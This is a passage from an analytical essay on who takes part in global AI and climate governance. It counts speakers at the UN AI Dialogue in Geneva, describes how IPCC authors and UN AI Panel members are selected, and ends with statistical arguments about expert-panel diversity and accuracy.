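The AI Dialogue also had two plenaries for governments and others together. The next table counts the six people named in the published programme for the first plenary and the 16 who, according to the United Nations, spoke in the second. It leaves out hosts, moderators and the people who reported back from the thematic sessions. The last column counts the co-chairs and panellists named in the programme for the first day's two thematic sessions.

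| Type of organisation | Governmental plenaries | Mixed plenaries | Thematic sessions, day one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments and the EU | 44 | 8 | 8 |
| UN and other intergovernmental bodies | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Companies and business associations | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Civil society and other non-profits | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Universities and academies | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| UN AI Panel members | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Other | 0 | 0 | 1 |
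| Total | 44 | 22 | 33 |

A few organisations could go in another row, but no reasonable sorting changes the main result. Government speakers were the largest group, even in the plenaries meant for everyone. Across all the plenaries counted, civil society and other non-profits had 5 of the 66 speaking turns, or about 8%.

Four of those five organisations are American or European, so a campaigner from a developing country was more likely to hear a compatriot speak in the plenary as a minister than as a representative of one of these organisations. That may be little help to a campaigner who came to Geneva to complain about that minister. The fifth organisation, the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), is a network with members in more than 60 countries. In the version of its keynote that APC (2026) published, its speaker told the plenary that he felt "a bit uneasy" about treating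 AI governance as a blank slate when older internet processes already existed.

In their joint report, published by the Global Network Initiative, the five civil society coalitions asked for an adequate share of the plenary slots that go to developing countries. They also found that women and Indigenous peoples were underrepresented and that opportunities for direct exchange with governments were limited. They asked the secretariat to confirm each speaker's place explicitly and to make any changes to panels at least two weeks ahead.

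Speaker line-ups changed. The programme named a minister from Trinidad and Tobago as co-chair of the session on AI divides, but Senegal's minister reported back from it. Some changes are unavoidable given ministers' schedules. A minister who loses a slot can have another meeting within the hour, but a campaigner who raised money for the fare by citing a speaking role may have nothing to show the sponsor if that role is lost.

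The coalitions asked mostly for notice and conversation. The organisers could fairly have refused a demand for more speaking slots, since more than 1,000 organisations took part and three minutes each would have taken over 50 hours. But the governmental segments included very little conversation. Ministers read prepared statements one after another, and hardly any responded to a point another government had made. Replacing some of the speeches with questions from the floor would have taken no more time.

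### The power of two minutes

Counting attendees misses the influence of chairs, who decide who speaks, what counts as agreement and what the summary includes. Jonas Tallberg's *The Power of the Chair* (2010), which compares negotiations on trade, the environment and European affairs, argues that chairs help parties reach deals but can also tilt those deals towards the chairs' own preferences.

At the AI Dialogue, a minister and someone from outside government co-chaired each thematic session, and each co-chair had two minutes to report to the closing plenary. Jovan Kurbalija, who co-chaired the session on AI divides, said its speakers spoke 12,084 words. Two minutes of ordinary speech is about 260 words, so a co-chair had room for roughly one word for every 46 spoken in the session.

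Linda Bonyo, founder of the Kenyan organisation Lawyers Hub, had four minutes instead of two for the session on human rights because her co-chair, a Spanish minister, was absent. She used part of the time to give the bluntest account the plenary heard of who was missing. She said that fewer civil society organisations were present than before, that nobody had spoken for the workers who label data for AI systems, and that two people she named had stayed away because of visa refusals.

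The two main co-chairs came from El Salvador and Estonia, whose UN missions are small. Aneja and Gupta see the appointments as an effort to shift influence away from the Western governments that usually dominate such forums. A small state that can spare one very capable ambassador may well gain more from chairing than from sending ten extra delegates. The work is heavy, though, and Estonia's ambassador said that three members of the team had spent 249 days on it.

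A short speech can also make an impression on a chair. The Maldives' minister said in his three minutes that his country of about half a million people had not come "to be a footnote". El Salvador's ambassador, one of the two chairs responsible for the summary, repeated the line in her closing remarks and said it had stayed with her. Nobody can tell whether it changed the summary.

### Speaking through a coalition

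Three delegations of two can cover six rooms between them by putting one person in each and comparing notes in the evening. The Group of 77 and China shares the work on a larger scale. In Geneva, Uruguay had five minutes to speak for the group, whose 134 members would have needed almost seven hours to speak for three minutes each. Members can still add their own points, as Lesotho did after endorsing the statements of both the Group of 77 and the African Group.

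At consultations in New York in April, three months before the Geneva session, the Group of 77 (2026) asked for help, including travel support, for representatives of developing countries. Members with no specialist in New York thus had someone to raise their practical problems.

There is some evidence that the coalition also influenced the co-chairs' summary. Uruguay, delivering the Group of 77's Geneva statement (2026), said that the next AI divide would be less about access to technology than about the capacity to shape, develop and govern it. According to CADE's account, the co-chairs' summary stresses moving beyond access towards the capacity "to develop, shape and govern AI". The same three verbs appear in both. Other speakers made the same point, including the co-chairs of two thematic sessions, so the coalition cannot take sole credit. But anyone writing a summary would find it hard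 to leave out a message that 134 governments endorse and several ministers repeat.

A country that speaks for a coalition cannot always say what it would say for itself, as Uruguay's two statements illustrate. The scholars at EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement Uruguay gave for the Group of 77. Uruguay's national statement did refer to AI grounded in international human rights law. The group's text presumably left this out because some members would not have agreed.

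A coalition works best for small states on subjects where members want the same thing, such as money and training. It is much weaker on subjects that divide them, such as rights and the risks of advanced AI. The members also differ in size, and China has its own specialists and channels. It does not appear among the 44 turns as a national speaker, but its Geneva ambassador spoke in the session on AI divides, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”*, 2026). A state that relies entirely on the group has no other way to raise what the group leaves out.

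A government that lets a coalition speak for it also has to send someone to the coalition's own meetings, where the members settle their position. If it sends nobody, the coalition speaks for it without its input.

### The United States in Geneva

Aneja and Gupta describe the United States as outside the AI Dialogue or at its edge. "At its edge" is more accurate, because an American representative spoke on the second afternoon, between the ministers of Bahrain and Singapore. She said that voluntary cooperation between government and industry was the only approach to AI security agile enough to work, and offered to share American technology with partner countries. She did not propose a role for the UN in setting rules.

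The United States has a large mission in Geneva and could have sent a cabinet member. It had already voted against the appointment of the UN AI Panel's members, so its modest presence looks like a matter of policy rather than logistics. The same goes for the 2025 climate conference in Belém, to which it sent no official delegation for the first time. Researchers who attribute all weak attendance to funding or visa problems would misread both cases.

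American influence reached Geneva through companies. Microsoft's president, who gave a keynote in the closing plenary, called the UN's role in AI governance indispensable, which was warmer than anything the US government said. A Google vice-president was on the programme for the session on AI opportunities. The leading powers also talk to each other directly. Romania's representative welcomed the bilateral dialogue between "leading AI powers", though Romania has no seat in it.

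In the closing panel, Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, explained why presence can matter so little. He said that companies decide which of the most capable systems to release, and their home governments decide which of those other countries may use. Neither decision was on the agenda in Geneva, so Malawi could have sent 50 delegates and spoken in every session without influencing either one.

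Attending can still be worth the money for small states. They can shape the parts of AI governance that depend on many governments, such as training schemes, shared standards and the UN's own programmes, and a state that stays away has less say in these. The United States can accept that loss because it has jurisdiction over most of the leading developers. Malawi has no such alternative, and if it misses a meeting, there may be nobody to raise its unreliable electricity supply when others decide what "capacity-building" should pay for.

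## Who is chosen to write the scientific assessments

Delegates at climate and AI meetings spend much of their time on findings that other people have already written down. The people who write a scientific assessment decide which studies to rely on and how confidently to state a result, and anyone who disagrees later has to argue against a finished draft. A place on the author team therefore probably brings more influence than a speaking slot. It also takes up part of several years, compared with a week for a delegate.

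### How the IPCC picks its authors

Governments first agree on the outline of each IPCC report, as they did for the seventh assessment in Hangzhou in February 2025. The IPCC then asks for nominations. Most candidates apply through a national "focal point", often the environment ministry or the weather service. They can nominate themselves or have a colleague do it, and the focal point decides which nominations to send to the IPCC.

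National focal points vary widely in how they nominate IPCC authors. Adam Standring, a sociologist who has interviewed dozens of IPCC authors, told the climate news site Carbon Brief that some governments advertise the call for nominations and forward every CV they receive (Tandon, *How the diversity of IPCC authors has changed over three decades*, 2023). Others make their own selection first, he said, and in some countries a candidate has to be "friendly" to the government.

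Observer organisations can also nominate people, so candidates do not need their government's support. This route mattered in 2025, when President Trump pulled the United States out of the Hangzhou meeting and ordered federal scientists to stop their IPCC work. NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, had eight authors in the sixth assessment and has one in the seventh, and that author's entry gives a retirement date of April 2025. Yet the country still has 55 authors, down from 74, according to *IPCC’s seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* (Tandon, 2025). Universities and scientific societies with observer status had nominated candidates.

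Under IPCC rules, the elected bureau seeks a range of scientific, technical and socio-economic views, a balance of men and women, and a mix of newcomers and veterans when it chooses authors from the nominees. *Participant Diversity*, a scholarly chapter on the selection, distinguishes a substantive reason for such criteria, that varied authors improve the content, from an instrumental one, that they make the result easier for the world to accept.

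The IPCC (2025) announced in August that the bureau members of its three working groups had chosen 664 of 3,771 nominees, or 18%, for the seventh assessment. The three groups cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change, and ways to limit it. The 18% is calculated from nominees only, so it leaves out scientists who never heard of the call or whose focal point discarded their application.

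### An unpaid job lasting three years

The IPCC pays its authors nothing for their time. Those appointed in August 2025 were due to hold their first meeting that December, and their reports should start to appear in mid-2028. Author teams also travel repeatedly. The nearly 100 people writing a special report on cities met in Osaka in early 2025 and again in Mombasa that July, according to the IPCC. The IPCC's trust fund helps pay fares for authors from developing countries, but not their salaries.

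A hypothetical author who spends one day a week on the report for three years gives it about 31 weeks of full-time work. For the researcher on $500 a month, that time is worth about $3,600, less than the $5,000 the IPCC budgets for a single journey to a plenary. Even if a donor pays the fare, someone still has to pay for the 31 weeks of work. A professor at a well-funded university can usually count the work as part of the job, but a consultant or a lecturer paid by the course loses the income.

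This filter works mostly before selection, because people who can't spare the time have no reason to apply. It also favours employers that gain from having an author on their staff. Tandon found that five authors come from the King Abdullah Petroleum Studies and Research Center in Saudi Arabia and one from the oil company Saudi Aramco. A small charity would find it harder to release an equally good economist, though their employers' support does not show that these authors are biased.

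Authors' accounts support this. People Tandon interviewed called the work "intense", "stressful" and "unsustainable", and mentioned trouble with funding and language. In *Adverse Climate*, authors from the sixth assessment describe barriers that limited the participation of colleagues from the global south, early-career scientists and people whose first language is not English. *Back to basics for the IPCC*, written by former IPCC support staff, also calls for action on barriers to authors from the global south. However, all of these people took part in the assessments, so their accounts are weak evidence of how many others the workload kept out.

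The IPCC has tried to lighten the load on authors by widening access to scientific literature in developing countries, where some universities cannot afford the journals. It has also expanded support for chapter scientists, who help author teams with drafts and references. A scheme funded by the health charity Wellcome selected 57 chapter scientists from 28 countries, almost half in Asia and 28% in Africa, according to ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste. Their help saves authors some hours of checking references, but it does not fund anyone to take over the authors' teaching.

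### Author lists from 1990 to 2025

Carbon Brief's data go back to the first assessment. Carbon Brief sorts authors by the country where they work, and counts North America, Europe, Japan, Australia and New Zealand as the global north and everywhere else as the global south. The totals and the shares of women for the two recent assessments come from the IPCC.

| | First assessment, 1990 | Sixth, 2021–23 | Seventh, chosen in 2025 |
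|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | about 100 | 721 | 664 |
| Countries where they work | about 20 | 87 | 90 |
| Share working in the global south | 11% | 38% | 42% |
| Share who are women | about 8% | 33% | 46% |

The share working in the south has almost quadrupled, though the latest increase was only four percentage points. It is now about half the south's share of world population, which is roughly 84%. The definition of the south is also generous, since it includes South Korea, Singapore and Saudi Arabia.

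Much of the change since 1990 came from a decline in the share of North American authors. Americans made up almost 30% of the first team, about 10% of the sixth and 8% of the seventh. Europe has over 200 of the new authors, and its share of authors is more than three times its share of the world's population. Africa has about 70, compared with 59 for the United Kingdom alone, and its share of authors is a little under 0.6 times its share of the population.

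The physical science group has consistently had the lowest share of authors from the south, and in the seventh assessment the impacts group has the highest. One plausible reason is that much physical climate science depends on supercomputers and satellites, while studying how drought affects farmers requires people who know the farms.

Women make up 52% of the impacts authors, 43% of the physical science authors and 42% of the mitigation authors, according to an IPCC progress report on gender. The report puts women's share in the sixth assessment at 44%, which would make the recent rise very small. But 44% is also the IPCC's figure for authors from developing and transition countries in that assessment, so someone probably copied the wrong number. Tandon's count of just over a third fits the 33% in the table.

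### Citizenship, employer and training

The seventh assessment looks more balanced when its authors are counted by citizenship rather than by where they work. Half are citizens of countries in the global south, while 42% work there, a difference of about 50 people. The IPCC reports that 51% are from developing and transition countries, which is so close to half that it probably counts by citizenship too.

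A country's total can change a lot depending on whether authors are counted by where they work or by citizenship. Of the 59 authors working in the UK, 28 are citizens of other countries, including Kenya and Chile. Nine of the 29 Indian citizens work outside India. Saudi institutions have 13 authors, but only five authors are Saudi citizens. Scientists from the global south told Carbon Brief that they often find it easier to join through an institution in the north, so some of the gap may reflect the selection process as well as ordinary academic migration.

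In *Who participates in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and why* (2011), Claudia Ho-Lem, Hisham Zerriffi and Milind Kandlikar counted authors by country and used regression to see which national characteristics were associated with participation. They found that 45% of countries, all of them developing, had never had an author. Among developing countries, income per person, population, use of English and levels of higher education helped predict which countries took part. The bureau can do little about any of these; a country with few universities, for example, has few people to nominate, whatever the selection criteria.

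*Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report* (2016), by Esteve Corbera, Laura Calvet-Mir and colleagues, traces where the 2014 mitigation report's authors had trained and worked, and who had published with whom. (Carbon Brief's data list 272 authors for that report.) American and British institutions dominated the authors' training, including that of authors from other countries. A small number of authors wrote together regularly. Europeans often published with colleagues from the large emerging economies, while Americans published more with one another.

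A Kenyan citizen with a British doctorate and a job in Nairobi counts as African by passport and employer but as British by training. All three ways of classifying authors are valid. Citizenship probably matters most to a government that wants to know whether its people took part. The employer's location gives a better idea of who had a salary and access to a library, and training gives some idea of which methods and assumptions the authors share.

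### Forty places on the UN AI Panel

The UN used an open call instead of the IPCC's national route. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* invited anyone with suitable expertise to apply directly between 25 September and 31 October 2025, in English, with a form and a CV of up to three pages. The call described membership as "a non-remunerated position". UN employees could not apply.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the UN's scientific panel on AI. ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the applications before the Secretary-General chose 40 people. About 1.5% of applicants were successful, compared with 18% of IPCC nominees. The two rates are not quite comparable, because many of the focal points that submit nominations to the IPCC screen out weak candidates first.

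Under resolution 79/325, the Secretary-General had to weigh expertise, an interdisciplinary perspective, and geographical and gender balance. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. The UN General Assembly also told the members to elect one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. In March 2026 the members elected the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Philippine journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa.

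Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries' bloc, writes in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted states to have more say in nominating experts, while the global north firmly opposed any channel for government influence. Iran argued that member states should keep firm control of the selection. Developing countries reasonably feared that an open contest would reward people whom rich institutions had already made famous, but a ministry may nominate its most loyal expert rather than its best.

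The compromise was to give government nominations "due consideration", and some governments used it. The University of Jijel's *Call for applications* shows that Algeria's higher education ministry told each of its university groupings to send in at least seven applications by 20 October, 11 days before the UN's deadline, so that officials could validate them. Algerian researchers could still apply to the UN on their own, but might reasonably have hesitated to bypass the ministry.

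### The members by region, sector and place of work

The table is based on the biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*. Each person is counted in the UN regional group of their listed nationality, and their sector and place of work are those of the first current post listed. Two biographies name no employer, so the table places Carlos Coello Coello at Cinvestav, a public research and teaching centre in Mexico, and Haitao Song at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The ratio compares a region's share of members with its share of UN member states.

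| UN regional group | Members | Ratio | University | Company | Other | People whose main job is in the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 0.7 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 0.9 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 0.6 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 4 | 0.6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Western Europe and Others | 15 | 2.5 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 21 |
| Place of work unclear | – | – | – | – | – | 3 |
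| Total | 40 | | 28 | 7 | 5 | 40 |

The UN AI Panel's 40 members represent 37 nationalities, with two members each from the United States, China and Germany. The panel has 19 women and 21 men, and 19 members come from Group of 77 countries. Africa has 20% of the seats, which matches its share of the world's population but is below its share of UN member states.

Members are less evenly spread by place of work than by nationality. At least 21, just over half, have their main job in Western Europe, North America, Australia, Israel or Turkey. Of the eight Africans, four work in Luxembourg, Switzerland, Canada and the United States, and three work in Kenya, South Africa and Uganda. The biography of the eighth, from Cabo Verde, does not give a location. Two members are American by nationality, but at least seven work in the United States.

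The limit on affiliations has spread the seats more than these figures suggest. Princeton University and ETH Zurich each have two members, the maximum, and might well have had more without the limit. The four come from Senegal, Latvia, Egypt and Germany, and none teaches in their home country. Under the two limits, a university can still fill its places with people of different nationalities, and a country's universities can together supply far more than two members.

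Rahimi-Midani (2025), in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger*, worried that the limits could exclude world-class researchers, especially people with two nationalities or several posts. The risk is greatest for American and Chinese researchers, whose countries have the largest AI industries. The risk of losing American expertise looks small, however, because at least seven members work in the United States. By contrast, only two members have their main jobs in China, and both are Chinese citizens.

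Oweke counts four members with main posts at large American technology firms. Their biographies list their employers as Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. The four are Ethiopian, French, German and Italian, so a table of nationalities alone would show none of the American industry's presence. A looser rule, which counts any company a member works for or helped to found, raises the number of members with business ties from 7 to 12. The additions include a Russian member who is also a managing director at Sberbank and a Chinese member who founded Alibaba Cloud.

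Training is harder to compare, because only five biographies list where the member earned a doctorate. All five doctorates are from American or British universities, and four of the five members come from Mexico, Cabo Verde, South Korea and Latvia. People are more likely to mention a famous university than an obscure one, so this is only weak evidence that the UN AI Panel's members resemble the IPCC authors whom Corbera and colleagues studied.

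### The vote of 12 February 2026

The General Assembly had created the UN AI Panel by consensus, but the United States asked for a recorded vote on appointing its members. Governments voted on the 40 names as a single list, so none could reject one candidate and approve the rest. The list passed by 117 votes to 2, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining and 72 member states not voting.

The American representative called the new panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. She said the United States would not give up authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). She also objected to the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen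 the panel's members.

*General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026), a United Nations meetings summary, records the replies. Uruguay, for the Group of 77, regretted that anyone had called a vote and asked for the fair inclusion of developing countries. Spain said that AI requires rules no state can build alone, and offered to host the first meeting in person. Mexico praised the panel's geographic and disciplinary balance. China wanted the experts to treat capacity-building as a core issue. The EU stressed scientific excellence and independence.

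These replies answered the complaint about the UN's mandate better than the one about transparency. The UN has published its criteria, the number of applicants and the names of the three reviewing bodies, but not how the reviewers scored people or drew up a shortlist, so outsiders can't check whether any outstanding candidate missed a seat because of regional balance. The UN holds more than 2,600 applications and could easily publish a table of applicants and members by nationality and place of work. That would help to show whether few members work in Africa because few people working there applied or because few of those applicants were chosen.

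Ukraine abstained, saying that the Russian member's links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank, raised concerns about a conflict of interest. The UK voted for the list but asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and handling disagreements.

### The International AI Safety Report

AI also has an older scientific assessment, which began at the Bletchley summit in 2023. The British government commissioned it and appointed Bengio as chair. Bengio then brought together the writers, while governments nominated people to a separate advisory panel. Panel members comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide the final text.

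The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first full edition, involved 96 experts. Thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich economies, nominated advisers. Of the 30 countries, 14 belong to the Western Europe and Others group, nine to Asia-Pacific, three each to Africa and Latin America, and one to Eastern Europe. Nearly all had attended the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, so invitations to that summit largely determined which governments could nominate someone for the report. The writers worked mostly at universities and research groups in North America and Europe.

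The second edition came out in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. It had more than 100 contributors and the backing of more than 30 countries and international organisations. *Time* reported that the United States declined to back it, although it had supported the first edition.

The UN AI Panel draws on a far wider range of countries than the International AI Safety Report, and governments formally appoint its members. The safety report has more people and a narrower subject, the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, so its chair can recruit a specialist for each part. The UN panel has 40 members covering everything from farming to child safety, which leaves only a few people for each topic. The two are also not fully independent, because Bengio leads both and Hoda Heidari of Carnegie Mellon University, who wrote for the first edition of the safety report, now sits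 on the UN panel as its Iranian member.

### Online meetings, unpaid hours and unknown fares

The UN AI Panel does most of its work online. Between March and July 2026 it held more than 60 virtual meetings and one three-day in-person session, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Spain's prime minister opened that session in the lower house of parliament in Madrid on 22 April, as La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez calls for a "responsible, humanist" artificial intelligence* (2026) reports.

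Bengio described the members' routine to the General Assembly in June, according to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The members divided into seven working groups, and most attended two or three meetings a week, including a plenary and a working group. Over the 17 weeks from the first meeting to publication, most members would have attended 34 to 51 meetings. If the meetings averaged 90 minutes, that is 51 to 77 hours each, not counting time spent reading papers and writing.

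Working online does not reduce these unpaid hours, and a weekly plenary has to fit the time zones of members in Chile, Uganda and Australia. Bengio considered the Madrid meeting "crucial" because it settled the report's structure and set up a small editorial group that kept the work moving. He asked governments to fund more such meetings.

The members had help from a secretariat that included nine rapporteurs from various UN agencies and three people from the United Nations University for editing and drafting, who reported to the members on content. This support makes it easier for a busy lecturer to serve. It also gives UN staff some part in the writing, although Oweke notes that governments had wanted to confine the UN to administration and logistics.

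Nobody has published who paid the members' fares to Madrid. The preliminary report thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which belongs to a private foundation, for financial and in-kind contributions, without giving amounts or purposes. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object to this and to the absence of public declarations of the members' interests. They say this is not evidence of capture, but they want itemised disclosure and a pooled fund. The International AI Safety Report's contributor lists give names and employers but not who paid for anyone's time or travel.

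If members of the UN AI Panel give their time without pay, their employers mostly bear the cost. This is fairly harmless when the employer is a public university, but more awkward when a technology company pays the salary of even a scrupulous member who is assessing its products. The workload will continue. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that members have started to publish thematic briefs, and they owe the General Assembly a full report in 2027.

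The EU pays the experts on the scientific panel that advises on its AI law, refunds their travel and requires them to be independent of AI providers, according to CEPIS's *European Commission Seeks Experts for New AI Scientific Panel*. At least 80% of the places go to nationals of the EU and its close partners, so the payments do little to help researchers in poorer countries. But the panel shows that paying scientific advisers is feasible.

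The UN could pay only those members whose employers do not already cover their time. If half of the 40 members claimed $400 a day for one day a week, the cost would be about $416,000 a year, less than the roughly $600,000 needed to bring one person from each of 120 countries to the AI Dialogue. Pooling the money would matter even more for pay than for travel, because an expert who depends on a single payer for a salary has more to lose than a delegate who depends on one for a plane ticket.

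## When breadth of origin helps an expert consensus, and when it costs accuracy

Someone who calls a scientific panel unrepresentative may mean any of three things. Its members may make the same mistakes because they learned from the same teachers and data. They may overlook questions or evidence that other people would have raised. Or people affected by the conclusions may reject them because they had no part in the panel. A wider membership can help in all three cases, but reducing shared errors may require different members than gaining wider acceptance.

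In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002) argue that scientific information influences decisions only if its users find it credible (technically believable), salient (relevant to a choice they face) and legitimate (produced by a fair process that considered their values and circumstances). A better-known article, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), uses the same scheme. Avoiding shared errors mainly improves credibility, better coverage mainly improves salience, and acceptance is close to legitimacy. The match is loose because credibility depends on the audience, which can disbelieve an accurate panel.

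Cash and colleagues argue that information tends to have little effect if it falls short on credibility, relevance to decision-makers or fairness of process. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, a scientific report of the 1990s, addressed questions that interested few of the governments it was written for, and they largely ignored it. In the IPCC's early years, participants from developing countries questioned the small number of scientists from those countries. Fixing one problem can cause another. Organisers who keep out sceptics to protect a report's credibility may make the process look unfair, and organisers who bring in interest groups may make the science look political. But adding scientists from developing countries to an assessment dominated by the north can improve all three qualities at once, if they bring knowledge that was missing.

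A panel's legitimacy also depends on who is judging it. When the General Assembly appointed the UN AI Panel, Britain counted independence, rigour and the ability to reflect diverse perspectives among the "essential ingredients" of the panel's legitimacy, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The United States objected to the UN doing this work at all, so no mix of nationalities would have satisfied it.

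### Forty experts who count as two

Suppose that a panel estimates a single number by averaging its members' answers. There are n experts with no systematic bias. Each one's error has variance v, and the errors of any two experts have correlation r. The sum of the errors then has n variance terms of size v and n(n − 1) covariance terms of size rv. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

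v(r + (1 − r)/n)

As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the first stays the same. The table applies the formula to a panel of 40, with invented values of v and r.

| Panel of 40 | v | r | Variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but similar | 1 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| Less accurate, more independent | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| Break-even point | 2.3 | 0.2 | 0.51 |
| Much less accurate, more independent | 4 | 0.2 | 0.88 |

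The more independent panel is more accurate at v = 1.5, although each of its members is a worse judge, but less accurate at v = 4. The two panels are equally accurate at about v = 2.3, when a typical error by a member of the more independent panel is about one and a half times as large as one by a member of the panel of similar experts. Adding members to the panel of similar experts hardly helps, since even with 4,000 members its variance would be 0.50.

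*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as some smaller number of independent ones. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives that number as n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of sources and r is the correlation between their errors. Forty experts whose errors correlate at 0.5 are worth about two independent experts of the same quality, and forty whose errors correlate at 0.2 are worth four or five.

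A single unusual member can be worth having even when a whole panel of such people would not be. Suppose 39 of the accurate but similar experts have one seat to fill, and a candidate's errors correlate at only 0.2 with each of theirs. If the candidate's error variance is below about five times the other experts', which allows typical errors more than twice as large, the candidate improves the average more than another similar expert would. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) reaches the same conclusion more generally and finds that the ideal addition is someone whose judgments differ as much as possible from everyone else's.

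These calculations assume that everyone's answer gets equal weight. But panels that write reports reach their conclusions by arguing, so a confident member with poor judgment can do far more damage than one vote in forty could. The members also have to know something about the subject. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) points out that if everyone in France guessed India's national income, the average would probably be wildly wrong.

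### Shared bias and the limits of nationality

The formula leaves out systematic bias. The expected squared error of an average is its variance plus the square of its bias, and a bias that every member shares does not shrink as the panel grows. Suppose a content filter misses 40% of threats written in Amharic, but all 40 panel members rely on English tests in which it misses 10%. Their estimate will be about 30 percentage points too low, and adding 400 members who rely on the same tests would not correct it.

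Arbuzov gives the example of 12 evaluators whose biases correlate at 0.9 because they trained alike. Averaging their judgments cuts random noise to 29% of a single evaluator's, but reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would, so the panel becomes more confident while staying nearly as biased as one person.

People make similar errors when they use the same data and methods or depend on the same employers, and nationality is a poor guide to whether they do. A Ghanaian and a Dane who trained in the same American laboratory may make the same errors more often than a Dane who studies labour markets and a Dane who designs chips. Many members of the UN AI Panel work far from their country of nationality, so r would be unknown even if the panel's nationalities were perfectly balanced.

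An organiser who wanted independent errors would do better to vary disciplines, data sources, employers and funders. The organiser could also give candidates questions with known answers and check whether the same candidates repeatedly err in the same direction. No one appears to have tested the UN panel or IPCC authors this way.

Nationality is more useful for the other two aims. It is a clue to which languages a person speaks and which failures they have seen, though a weaker one if they left the country at 18. It matters most for acceptance, because a government checking a list for its own people will look at nationality first.

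### Majorities and searchers

People often cite two mathematical results to argue that a large or varied group will judge well. The older is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785. It assumes that voters choose between two answers and that each voter is independently right with the same probability. If that probability is above one half, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right. For example, if each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority of a group of 41 is right about 90% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 10% of the time.

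Real voters share evidence, concepts and training, which tends to make them right or wrong together, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. Secret voting does not prevent this, because people who never influence one another can still have read the same misleading study. In a more realistic version of the theorem, the majority in a very large group is right only as often as the shared evidence points the right way. If that evidence misleads most voters on one question in five, the majority gets about one question in five wrong, however large the group is.

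Adding weaker members to an expert panel can make its majority judgment more or less accurate, depending on how much weaker they are, even when everyone's errors are independent. Three experts who are each right 80% of the time produce a correct majority 90% of the time. Adding two members who are right 70% of the time raises that figure to 91%, but if the two are right only 60% of the time, it falls to 87%.

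Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, studied search rather than voting. Their simulated problem solvers look for the highest of 2,000 random values arranged in a circle. Each solver has three step sizes, such as 1, 4 and 11, and moves forward by one of them whenever that leads to a higher value. When one gets stuck, the next continues from there. With steps of up to 12, a group of ten randomly chosen solvers averaged 94.5 out of 100, compared with 92.6 for a group of the ten that did best alone. The best solvers had similar step sizes, so they got stuck in the same places.

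Every solver in Hong and Page's study was competent. In one run the best scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3, a much narrower gap than that between a specialist and a randomly chosen member of the public. Hong and Page also distinguished differences in how people approach problems from differences in race, gender or origin. They thought the two kinds of difference might often go together, but warned that groups of mixed identity can have more conflict and less trust.

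Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem giving conditions under which, in their words, "diversity trumps ability". Page later said the claim was as true as 1 + 1 = 2, and universities and government agencies cited it.

### Thompson's objection and the replies

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized both the theorem and the simulation. She gave a small counterexample that satisfies the theorem's assumptions but not its conclusion. Adding the assumption that no two solutions have the same value repairs the theorem, but she considers the repaired version trivial. The assumptions imply that no solver always succeeds alone, that all of them together always succeed, and that extra copies of a solver add nothing. The theorem then compares a random group large enough to contain every solver with a group made up only of copies of the best one.

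Thompson's example has six solvers. One person draws 50 at random, with repeats, and almost certainly gets all six. Another draws 10,000 and keeps the best 50, which are almost certainly copies of the same solver. The first group does better, but no employer can hire 50 copies of an applicant. Thompson also reran the simulation with groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, and these groups did worse than the median random group. She concluded that randomness, which often improves computer algorithms, had produced the original result.

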